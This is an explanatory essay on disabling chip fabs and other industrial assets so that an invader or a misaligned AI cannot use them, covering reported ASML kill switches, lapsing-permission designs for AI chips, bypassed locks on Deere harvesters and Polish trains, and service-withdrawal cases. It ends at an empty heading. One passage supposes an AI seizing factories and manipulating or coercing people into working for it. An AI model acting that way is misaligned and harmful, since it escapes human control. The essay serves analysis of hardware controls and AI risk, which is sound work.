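# Disabling or destroying critical factories to keep them from an enemy or a misaligned AI

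## What it takes to make a factory useless to whoever seizes it

Industrial denial means making a factory or other productive asset useless to an opponent who captures it. Retreating armies have long done this by wrecking their own mines, mills and crops. In the 2020s the discussion has moved to computer chips, especially in Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. Some American analysts have proposed destroying TSMC's plants if China invades. Press reports have described a way for ASML, the Dutch company that builds the plants' most important machines, to switch those machines off remotely. A newer question is whether people could keep industry from being controlled by a misaligned AI, meaning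 an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would oppose.

In all of these cases, the practical question is whether people who lose control of a factory can ensure that nobody else can use it. The prospects look unusually good for a chip plant because it needs so much from outside, but they depend on how fast the new holder can get those things back.

### Inside a chip factory

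A chip factory, or fab, turns silicon wafers (thin, polished discs) into chips. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, this takes up to six months and hundreds of steps. Most of those steps are part of a cycle that the fab repeats for every layer of the chip. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine, also called a scanner, prints the circuit pattern into the resist with light. Baking and developing fix the pattern, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material, and a beam of ions may adjust the silicon's electrical properties. Machines then remove the leftover resist.

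The printing step sets the limit on how small the circuits can be. The finest feature a scanner can print follows a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers other improvements in optics and process. Shorter wavelengths print smaller circuits, so the industry distinguishes two kinds of machine by wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners are older and still print most layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, print the finest layers of the most advanced chips.

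An EUV scanner is a very delicate machine. To produce its light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second; one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one vaporises it into a glowing plasma. This happens 50,000 times a second, according to ASML's website. Mirrors then carry the light to the wafer, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* states that each mirror must sit within a nanometre of its correct position. TRUMPF, the German firm that supplies the laser, says the whole machine weighs 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. ASML's annual report states that the smallest features would be impossible to print without the company's control software.

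### What a fab consumes

Whoever holds TSMC's fabs first needs electricity from the grid to run them. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* records that the company used 30,990 gigawatt-hours of energy in 2025, about 92.8 percent of it purchased electricity. Those purchases averaged roughly 3.3 gigawatts, about what three large nuclear reactors produce. TSMC's own solar panels supplied around 25 gigawatt-hours over the year, less than a tenth of one percent of the energy it used.

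The need for water is nearly as demanding. Fabs repeatedly wash wafers with ultrapure water to remove microscopic residue, as Eco-Business' *Thirsty tech* explains. Fortune (2021) cited an estimate that an average fab uses 20,000 tonnes a day, about as much as a city of 58,000 people. TSMC's plants in the Tainan science park take 120,000 cubic metres a day, an eighth of the regional supply. Even that figure understates the dependence, because in 2025 the company recycled about two and a half times as much water as it drew from the tap. A broken treatment plant would therefore disrupt a fab even if its reservoir were full.

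A chip factory also needs gases and chemicals, including carbon tetrafluoride for etching, nitrogen trifluoride for depositing films, ammonia, high-purity alcohol and photoresists. TSMC runs thousands of scrubbers at 700 to 1,000 degrees Celsius to treat the exhaust.

Machines also wear out. In an EUV scanner, the mirror that collects light from the tin plasma gets dirty, and although it now lasts well over a year, someone must eventually swap it for a clean one, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. ASML, which makes the scanners, took in about €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its total sales.

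Skill is the hardest input to count. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee considered what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee offered a guess that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each have specialized knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly, and much of it is not in any manual. The scenario is extreme, since an invader would probably capture or hire at least some of the staff.

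Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable" because they need materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software from Europe, Japan and the United States (reported by NBC Bay Area). Liu also said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" (Taipei Times, 2022). He had an obvious reason to want Beijing to believe this, but Pham and Scholten (2026) make a similar argument in *The Chain of Peace*. They contrast fabs with the oil and farmland that conquerors used to fight over. An army that takes an oil field has the oil, while an army that takes a fab has only one link in a supply chain that no single country owns. They add that if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favour an invasion.

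Given time, skilled people can keep a lithography machine running even after its original suppliers have stopped supporting it. According to ASML's records, about 95 percent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still running. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 scanners, a model from the early 1990s, remain in use, and ASML plans to keep them going until at least 2035 by redesigning obsolete electronics, recovering lost documents and reverse-engineering old parts. ASML has its own engineers and supplier relationships, yet it still lists the loss of knowledge through retirement as a problem. An occupier would have much less to work with, though not nothing.

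### Five ways to deny a factory

The means of denial differ most in how easily someone can undo them.

The gentlest method is remote shut-off, in which the maker or owner stops a machine by sending a command or by withholding a permission it needs to keep running. Nothing breaks, so the same people can switch the machine back on if the alarm proves false. But whoever seizes the machine also gets it intact, and only needs to bypass the shut-off to use it.

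Service withdrawal takes longer to have an effect. The equipment maker stops providing repairs, parts, software updates and expert help, and the fab degrades as things wear out. The Council on Foreign Relations favours this route for Taiwan. It argues that American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make irreplaceable deposition and inspection tools, could leave captured fabs unable to maintain their equipment without any use of force. That seems right, but the argument gives no timetable. A mirror can last more than a year, so the wait for at least that part to wear out might be that long. Resuming service reverses most of the damage.

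Removing key parts stops production at once, if someone is on site with enough time to do it. The owners can reinstall the parts later if they still have them. An occupier who holds several fabs may be able to assemble a working set from the parts left behind, so removing parts from one fab accomplishes little if the fab next door is untouched.

Evacuating the staff keeps their tacit knowledge from whoever seizes the factory. Some may refuse to leave, though, and those who do leave find other jobs, so an evacuation is harder to complete and to reverse than it sounds.

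When owners destroy their own assets ahead of an advancing enemy, it is usually called scorched earth. Whoever seizes the site can't reverse demolition the way they might bypass a lock, but the owners also give up any hope of getting the factory back.

This ordering matters because the people in charge must usually decide before they know whether they will lose the plant. If they shut it down by mistake, they might lose some days of production, but if they demolish it by mistake, they lose the fab. Owners will therefore probably use the reversible measures early and put off the irreversible ones, perhaps until it is too late. They would most like a measure that they can reverse and the occupier cannot, such as a lock whose key is in another country, though such a lock might not hold against a determined state with physical possession of the machine.

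### Denial is not deterrence

Writers on this subject often confuse deterrence with denial. Deterrence prevents an act by convincing the other side that it would fail or that their losses would outweigh their gains. Denial makes the factory useless to whoever seizes it, whether or not the threat of doing so prevents the seizure.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will fail. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) argue in *Beyond deterrence* that this pairing has left denial poorly understood, and they treat denial as a strategy in its own right that aims to frustrate an adversary's military power. One of the four forms they describe, capability elimination, leaves the adversary without the means to use some kind of force at all. Their examples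 include the Allied commando raids on heavy-water plants that served the Nazi nuclear programme, and the bombing of the Ruhr, Germany's main source of coal and steel. Disabling a fab before an enemy can run it is similar, except that the fab starts out in friendly hands.

The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that a threat to the fabs would restrain China, whose claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry, but it is confident that the United States could stop China from gaining working fabs. These two goals, deterrence and denial, can also conflict. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but an opponent who knows about it can stockpile parts and train engineers.

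### Measuring what denial achieves

A factory that nobody can ever use again is a very high standard, and few measures short of killing an entire industry would meet it. A better measure is delay. Recovery time, T, is the time from denial until the new holder has useful output again, by whichever route is quickest:

T = min(repair, replacement from elsewhere, substitution, rebuilding)

Repair means getting the disabled machines to work, whether by fixing them or by defeating a lock. Replacement from elsewhere means obtaining equivalent machines, perhaps by buying them second-hand (ASML sold 27 used and 300 new lithography machines in 2025) or by seizing another plant. Substitution means doing the same job in a different way. For example, DUV scanners can print some fine layers in several passes instead of the single pass an EUV scanner needs, though this adds steps and complexity. Rebuilding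 means making the equipment and the plant from scratch, which for a modern scanner would involve doing the work of many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that repair takes 1 year, replacement 2 and rebuilding 10, and that no substitute exists. Denial then gains only 1 year, because whoever seizes the factory would choose the quickest route. If the owners demolish the machines, repair becomes impossible, but this drastic and irreversible step raises the delay only to 2 years. To get near 10, they would also have to block replacement.

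A fab, however, needs all of its inputs together. The formula applies to each missing input separately, and if the occupier works on all of them at once, the slowest one determines the total delay. If power returns in a week, parts in six months and a trained workforce in three years (invented figures again), the fab makes no useful chips for three years. This is why there is interest in chokepoints, which are inputs with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute. Blocking one essential input is enough if every way of obtaining it is slow. Even after all the inputs are restored, a fab that restarts with empty production lines may wait up to six months for its first finished chips.

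Four tests follow for any actual case of denial:

- Did anyone trigger it? A plan that nobody carries out gains no time at all.
- Was it in time? Service withdrawal that stops a factory after 18 months is worth little in a war that lasts six.
- How complete was it? One surviving plant, or one warehouse of spares, can supply the quick route that the others lack.
- How fast did output return? This is T itself, as events recorded it and not as planners forecast it.

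The same measure applies to a misaligned AI. An AI that can commandeer existing industry does not need to bootstrap its own, that is, build it up from a small set of tools, each generation of which makes the next. Denying it advanced machines would therefore not necessarily hold it back for decades. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She pointed out that AI systems might take control well before that stage, while still depending on people for physical work, or might manipulate or coerce people into supplying what they lack. Luisa Rodriguez relays a scenario from an interview in which car factories switch to making robots, with unskilled workers taking instructions from an AI over their phones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) forecasts very fast growth once machines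 can do all the work, but even there the automated sector grows out of the existing economy. In terms of the formula, even an enormous rebuilding time would be irrelevant if the AI could get a replacement from elsewhere by taking over another factory whose workers will follow its instructions. In the debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that is roughly right, human labour is the largest input that people could withhold, though an AI might obtain it by paying for it.

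## Remote shut-off of lithography machines and other equipment

The best-known possible example of a shut-off controlled from another country is the one ASML reportedly has for its EUV scanners. On May 21, 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan. TechCentral carried the story in full. Nearly everything publicly known about this "kill switch" comes from that story, and people who retell it often add to it.

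### What Bloomberg's sources said

All the sources were anonymous. Two said that US officials had privately raised concerns with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said that the Dutch government had met with ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials it could disable the machines remotely. The same two said the Netherlands had also run simulations of a possible invasion to better assess the risks. The sources gave only one detail about how the shut-off works, which is that ASML can force an EUV machine to stop remotely as part of the regular servicing and updates it needs.

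They were talking only about EUV machines. ASML had by then shipped more than 200 of these, at over €200 million each, and TSMC had bought more than any other chipmaker. The story contains no claim about DUV scanners. If those kept running, whoever held the fabs could no longer make the most advanced chips but could still make many others, some of them quite good. Huawei had already released a smartphone in 2023 with chips made on older ASML machines.

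The evidence about TSMC is thinner. Bloomberg reports in its opening sentence that both companies have ways to disable the machines, but the only supporting detail is that ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customers do part of the routine maintenance and have access to the machines' systems. TSMC's engineers could presumably stop a scanner that they help to maintain, but no source addressed the more important question of whether they could do so in a way that an occupier's engineers couldn't undo.

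ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US departments of defense and commerce did not reply. So the public does not know, among other things, who may order a shut-off, whether anyone has ever tried it on a working scanner, or what it would take to turn the machine back on.

Bloomberg also cited Mark Liu's remark to CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories inoperable, and took it as a hint that a remote shut-off exists. The remark is weak evidence for one, because the reasons Liu gave were about imported supplies, not a remote switch.

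Taiwan's government came closest to confirming the story two days later. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) recounts that a lawmaker asked the new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," Wu replied, adding that people can remotely control or stop any machine connected to the internet. He was speaking about networked machines in general, and did not say that ASML's scanners contain a shut-off or that Taiwan had agreed to one.

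Later versions hardened all this. The Bangkok Post ran an edited copy that begins by announcing that "plans are in place" to disable the machines, where the original had only "ways" to do it. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* had ASML installing the switch during servicing and running the invasion simulations itself, although the sources had attributed the simulations to the Netherlands. In TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), the reporter noted that ASML's embedded software has millions of lines of code and guessed that a kill switch might be somewhere among them. (TNW had asked ASML, which declined to comment again.)

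Even Jared McKinney, who teaches international security at the US Air War College and co-wrote the 2021 proposal that Taiwan should threaten to wreck its own fabs, went further than the evidence. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, wrote that the Dutch government "has exercised using" the switch. Bloomberg's sources spoke of simulating an invasion, which officials can do in a tabletop exercise without touching a scanner.

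ASML probably has some ability to shut off its lithography scanners remotely. It writes the software that runs them and supplies the updates, and a company that can change a machine's software can usually stop the machine. But this is an inference from how the machines work, and it doesn't establish whether ASML has built and tested a dedicated shut-off or only knows that it could improvise one.

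ASML has since said more about monitoring its machines than about shutting them off, in response to a US allegation that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied the allegation, as reported in DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, an internal ASML presentation lists 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired ones. The presentation reportedly describes the scanners as communicating continuously with ASML, which lets the company detect interruptions and abnormal activity. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML told American officials it knows the exact location of all 340.

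This makes the 2024 story somewhat more believable because it shows that a permanent link exists, though not what ASML can send over it. A scanner could report its condition continuously without accepting a command to stop. If an occupier unplugged it, ASML would learn that something was wrong but might be unable to respond.

In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in July that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries. The questions were about the China allegation, but the same policy would presumably cover a shut-off. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government has publicly confirmed or denied that a shut-off exists.

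Some analysts think a remote shut-off hardly matters. Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, argued in ioplus' *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024) that it would be enough for ASML to stop maintaining the machines. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASML keeps roughly 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' fabs, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. Withdrawing that support would still disable the machines more slowly than a remote shut-off would.

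Neither measure affects chips that already exist. Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat, told ioplus that a shut-off during an invasion would come too late because the chips would already be in the ships and planes heading for Taiwan.

### Stop commands and lapsing permissions

Engineers can design a machine to run until it receives a remote command to stop, or to run only while it holds a permission that expires after a fixed period unless someone renews it. They call the second design a dead man's switch, after the control that stops a train if the driver lets go of it. Bloomberg's sources spoke of ASML forcing a shut-off, which sounds like the first design, but nobody has described the mechanism well enough to be sure.

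A stop command has to get through several steps, and it fails if any one of them fails:

P(stop) = P(someone decides in time) × P(the message arrives) × P(the machine obeys)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is about 0.3, so a mechanism that works 90% of the time in bench tests would stop the machine less than a third of the time. The mechanism's reliability contributes least to the failure because it is the highest of the three probabilities.

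McKinney worries that a stop command from the Netherlands might never reach Taiwan's fabs. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before it invades, while also jamming signals and attacking networks. Chinese vessels have already cut the two cables that link the outlying island of Matsu to Taiwan, whether by accident or on purpose. Satellites could carry the command instead, but McKinney judged in 2024 that the capacity Taiwan was acquiring through the operator Eutelsat OneWeb was inadequate. Unlike SpaceX's Starlink satellites, OneWeb's don't pass data to each other, which makes the service easier to jam.

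McKinney nonetheless prefers this kind of "soft kill" to explosives, because it could stop all the machines almost simultaneously and would be hard to trigger by accident. McKinney also thinks that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. This seems doubtful. It helps that a foreign company is out of the invader's reach, but the company would also have to disable its largest customer's machines in response to events on the other side of the world, perhaps within a few hours.

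ASML could get around the cable problem by sending the command early, while the cables still work, and reversing it if no invasion comes. This would require someone to make a costly decision based on an uncertain warning. Alternatively, TSMC's own staff could stop the machines from inside the fab, which needs no cable but depends on them carrying out the shut-down as soldiers approach.

A lapsing permission avoids the problem, because cutting the cables is exactly what makes the machine stop. Its failures are different ones.

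| Event | With a stop command | With a lapsing permission |
|---|---|---|
| The owners decide to stop the machine and the link works | It stops at once | It stops when the current permission runs out |
| An invader cuts the link before anyone decides | It keeps running | It stops when the permission runs out |
| An earthquake or a ship's anchor cuts the link in peacetime | It keeps running | It stops if the outage outlasts the permission |
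| The people in charge cannot agree | It keeps running | It keeps running if renewal is automatic, and stops if renewal needs their agreement |
| An enemy steals the signing key | The enemy can stop other people's machines | The enemy can renew permissions indefinitely |
| The owners lose every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the machine remotely | The machine stops for good |

If the permission lasts for a time L and the authoriser renews it constantly, the equipment keeps running through any outage shorter than L, but an invader who cuts the link can also keep using it for up to L. The owners therefore want L to be longer than any outage they expect in peacetime and shorter than the time an invader needs to make something useful.

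In a chip fab these two requirements are fairly easy to satisfy together, because a wafer can take up to six months to finish. If L were 30 days, Taiwan could lose all of its cables for most of a month without any scanner stopping. An invader who captured a fab on the first day would not have time to start and finish a new wafer, but could complete some of those already in progress, particularly those that had been through their EUV steps. A plant that makes artillery shells every day would need a much shorter permission.

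Permissions that expire unless renewed are meant to make an invasion of Taiwan less profitable, but they would also make a blockade more damaging. China could cut the cables, jam the satellites, and wait for TSMC's scanners to stop, all without invading. A customer might also reasonably hesitate to pay €200 million for a machine that stops working unless a foreign company keeps approving it.

### The published design for AI chips

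ASML has not published a design, so the best worked example of a lapsing permission comes from a proposal for the chips that train and run AI systems. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into every chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and prevents it without recent authorisation. Petrie chose this over a stop command because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and disconnected from the internet.

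A renewal works like this:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and sends back the result, which serves as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to a stored usage allowance.

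Every operation then reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs a new licence to use it again.

The nonce stops people from reusing old licences. With 128 bits it has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Petrie supposes that the authoriser has already issued 36 trillion licences, and puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 10⁻²⁵. (The inputs given for this are 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years. They multiply to 3.65 trillion, so the chance is really about ten times smaller. It is negligible either way.)

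Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so a chip has room for thousands of them. Ten thousand blocks would use less than half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker usually has to succeed only once to defeat a computer's security, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits right beside them. The chip also stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for the attacker to extract.

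Petrie also sketches a backup block that uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. An eavesdropper who recorded about 100 licences over five years would know at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence. That would take roughly 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block accepts one attempt per second. So this lock delays an attacker, as the other forms of denial do, although the attacker could work on many blocks at once.

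The weak points that would matter most in a war are outside the chip. Someone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, and all of the thousands of blocks would accept them. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would become permanently useless, even to their rightful owners. Keeping backups in several places guards against this but gives thieves more places to try. Network disruption would cut off honest users along with everyone else, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback.

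For a fab in Taiwan, these weaknesses are a reason to keep the key abroad. An invader would capture a key kept in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, along with the machines. An army could not reach a key in the Netherlands, but hackers could, as could an AI with access to the authoriser's systems.

No chip with these blocks exists yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and classes embedded off-switches as still needing research and development, because they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A milder scheme would slow a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel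 already sells a similar product that switches processor features on and off, so the basic idea is commercially proven, at least among customers who aren't trying to defeat it.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Whoever could switch off a country's chips would have great leverage over it, and many states would refuse to accept that. People have proposed requiring several countries to agree before anything shuts down, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Requiring agreement would also slow a shut-off, which is a drawback when it is a response to an invasion.

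Ansari also argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, much as international nuclear inspections do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. This is a sensible standard for a treaty, whose members have something to lose if inspectors catch them. It would do little against an army that has already invaded and doesn't care whether anyone detects its tampering.

Petrie's signing scheme could be adapted to a scanner without much difficulty, but most of the physical protection would not carry over. That protection relies on circuits too fine for most common editing tools to alter, and on the number of chips an attacker would have to modify, since the aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and a state that openly attacks the chips is harder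 to stop. An occupier of Taiwan would be such a state, and it would find scanners easier to attack than chips. Technicians need access to a scanner's control electronics to maintain it. Only 314 EUV systems are working in the world, and each costs over €200 million, so the occupier could afford to assign a team of engineers to every one it captured.

### Locks in the field

Nobody has yet used a remote shut-off on a captured chip fab. The closest evidence comes from farm machinery, machine tools and trains.

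In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership of 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million. CNN reported that May, citing an unnamed local businessman, that the thieves had shipped some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya. They couldn't turn on the combine harvesters, because someone had locked them remotely. CNN did not say who, but the dealer and Deere are the obvious candidates.

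The lock held at first, but the same businessman said that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to get around it. CNN did not report whether they succeeded. In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, that someone with physical access could take full control of the computer behind a Deere tractor's touchscreen. The demonstration was not on a locked harvester, but it suggests that competent people with physical access would eventually have defeated the lock. Even a temporary lock may have been enough, because a harvester that misses the harvest is of little use until the following year.

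In the meantime, the thieves could strip the harvesters for spare parts, which the businessman expected to bring in some money even if the machines never ran again. A locked scanner would also be valuable for parts, probably more so than a harvester, since an occupier trying to keep a few EUV machines running without ASML would badly want parts from the others.

Some machine tools lock themselves when they are moved, without needing a remote command or an internet connection. Computer-controlled tools that cut metal very precisely can make parts for missiles and for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and export authorities worry that a buyer will declare a harmless use and then move the tool to a weapons plant. Several makers, including DMG Mori and Mazak, therefore fit sensors that detect when someone relocates the machine. The controller then locks until the maker authorises a restart,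 which gives the maker a chance to ask where the machine is now.

It is hard to tell how well these locks work. Foreign machine tools have continued to reach Russian factories through intermediaries since 2022, despite sanctions. Some may have had no sensor. In other cases, the maker may have been tricked into authorising a restart, or a technician may have bypassed the lock. Trade records don't show which of these happened. A locked tool is worth only its parts until someone unlocks it, which restores its full value.

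A more basic limitation of relocation locks is that they don't stop an army that captures a fab from using the scanners where they stand, and it would have every reason to leave them there. Tom's Hardware relays ASML's assurance that customers cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall an EUV scanner without the company's help, but this addresses smuggling, not occupation. Ansari describes a similar idea for AI chips, called region locking, which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. The holder would at least have to keep proving where the chip is, and the authoriser could stop approving chips located in Taiwan if Taiwan fell.

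The clearest case of outsiders defeating a lock comes from a civilian railway in Poland. In 2022 an independent workshop called SPS was overhauling trains that the Polish manufacturer Newag had built for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. After the mechanics had serviced the trains according to the manual and reassembled them, the trains would not move, although their onboard computers reported no faults. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who examined the control software and concluded that it had been written to immobilise the trains under certain conditions. Those that could trigger it included standing idle for many days and spending time at the coordinates of workshops that belonged to Newag's competitors.

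The researchers published their findings in December 2023. Newag has denied putting any locks in the software, has suggested that someone else tampered with it, and has sued both the researchers and SPS. If the researchers are right, the manufacturer had programmed the trains to stop under certain conditions, and the workshop met those conditions without knowing they existed. Nobody would have needed to send a command.

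The lock kept several of the railway's trains out of service for months. Then a handful of researchers got them running again without the original source code or Newag's help, and the trains went back to carrying passengers. The researchers' main advantages were time and physical access to the trains, including working ones they could use for comparison.

An occupier of Taiwan would have time, access and a far larger team, though it might lack a working scanner for comparison if ASML had managed to stop all of them. Judging by the Polish trains, a software lock alone would probably hold for months rather than decades, but a commuter train is weak evidence about an EUV scanner. A scanner would be harder to get working, because the software an occupier would have to alter also controls the light source and mirrors. A clumsy bypass could leave a machine that switches on but prints nothing usable.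 An occupier who got past the lock would still have to maintain the scanner without ASML, whereas the Polish workshop already knew how to do everything else the trains needed.

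## What happens to machines when their maker withdraws service

Many people expect captured fabs to fail without maintenance, but they seldom say how soon. Since 2018, Western equipment makers have withdrawn from chip plants in China and machine shops in Russia, usually under export controls or sanctions, and these cases provide some evidence. One Chinese plant missed its launch and made nothing significant for years. Another lost its American engineers within about a week, but a year later was selling some of the most advanced memory chips in the world.

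### What the service engineers do

Chipmaking tools need continual servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron (a Japanese maker of deposition and etching tools) keep engineers in their customers' fabs to calibrate the tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill that would restrict this work, defines servicing more broadly, to include installation, overhauls, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training, process adjustments and advice on good maintenance practice, whether provided on site or remotely.

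Calibration is the most frequent maintenance task. A scanner must align each layer of a chip with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and its alignment drifts, so engineers constantly measure and correct it. A fab's own staff can do much of this if they have the maker's software and know how to use it.

Consumable parts come next. A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which fires electric discharges through a mixture of gases. The gas degrades and staff have to refresh it, and the chamber around it erodes. These lasers fire up to 6,000 pulses a second, and a chamber typically lasts tens of billions of pulses. If a chamber lasts 50 billion pulses and the laser fires at full rate a third of the time, the chamber will wear out in about nine and a half months.

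EUV scanners have other parts like this. The device that shoots the tin droplets has typically lasted weeks or months, much less time than the collector mirror. The lenses, the remaining mirrors and the moving stages can last many years, but an occupier who broke one would have great trouble replacing it.

Without service, a scanner would probably lose precision before it stopped running. A scanner that has drifted out of alignment still prints wafers, but its yield, the share of chips that work, is lower. An occupier might accept a yield low enough to bankrupt a commercial chipmaker.

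### How long a scanner lasts without them

Published estimates are few and they disagree. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the tools in China's advanced fabs would be inoperable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months before yields degrade, without naming a source for the estimate. ChinaTalk itself concluded, after talking to people in government and industry, that the fabs would not stop suddenly. The estimates differ partly because some measure the time until chip production gets worse and others the time until the machines stop.

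These estimates all concern DUV machines, because ASML has not sold EUV scanners to China. An EUV scanner would presumably fail sooner, since it has more short-lived parts and far fewer people know how to repair it, but this is a guess based on how the machine works.

ChinaTalk is optimistic about the Chinese fabs mainly because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally, and some of the engineers work for Chinese subcontractors. If the companies left, the fabs could hire these engineers at a higher salary. A few specialised jobs do need people from the Netherlands.

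Replacement parts would be harder to find than people to service the machines. When a DUV scanner's laser wears out, the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and there is a busy trade in unauthorised parts copied from leaked designs. Even so, according to ChinaTalk, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years if the scanners did become inoperable. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but Chinese-built lithography machines are not.

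The estimates also tend to treat each machine separately, although a fab can take parts from one scanner to repair another. Suppose that 300 interchangeable scanners each use up one laser chamber a year, and that the chambers now in them are half worn on average. With no spares, the fleet has 150 machine-years of running left. Its owner could run all 300 scanners for six months, or run 100 scanners for eighteen months by using chambers from the other 200. A stock of 300 new chambers would raise the total to 450 machine-years, enough to run 100 scanners for four and a half years.

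These numbers are invented, and a real fleet contains several models with many different parts that can fail. But the arithmetic matters for denial because an operator who needs commercial volumes runs out of parts quickly, while one who needs only enough chips for missiles or a few data centres can make the same stock last several times longer.

### A plant that had not opened

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed Chinese company that had built a plant costing more than $5 billion to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. On October 29, 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that American firms could no longer supply it without a licence. Days later prosecutors charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American memory maker. (A US judge acquitted it in 2024.)

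Engineers from the American toolmakers soon left. Jinhua's most important partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, had been developing the manufacturing process and suspended that work within days. Jinhua was still in trial production. The line was reportedly idle by the spring of 2019. A year after the withdrawal the company had no commercial output, and after three years it still had no significant output, as far as outsiders could tell. By late 2024 the Asian trade press was naming Jinhua among the sellers of cheap, older types of DRAM, so the delay lasted years but was not permanent.

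Jinhua is a good example of how to stop a factory from opening, but a much weaker guide to what happens when suppliers withdraw from a working fab. Its production lines were unfinished, it could not yet run its borrowed process by itself, and it had no experience to fall back on. Losing UMC may also have hurt it more than losing the toolmakers, though people who think supplier withdrawal is decisive often cite the case.

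### A plant that was already running

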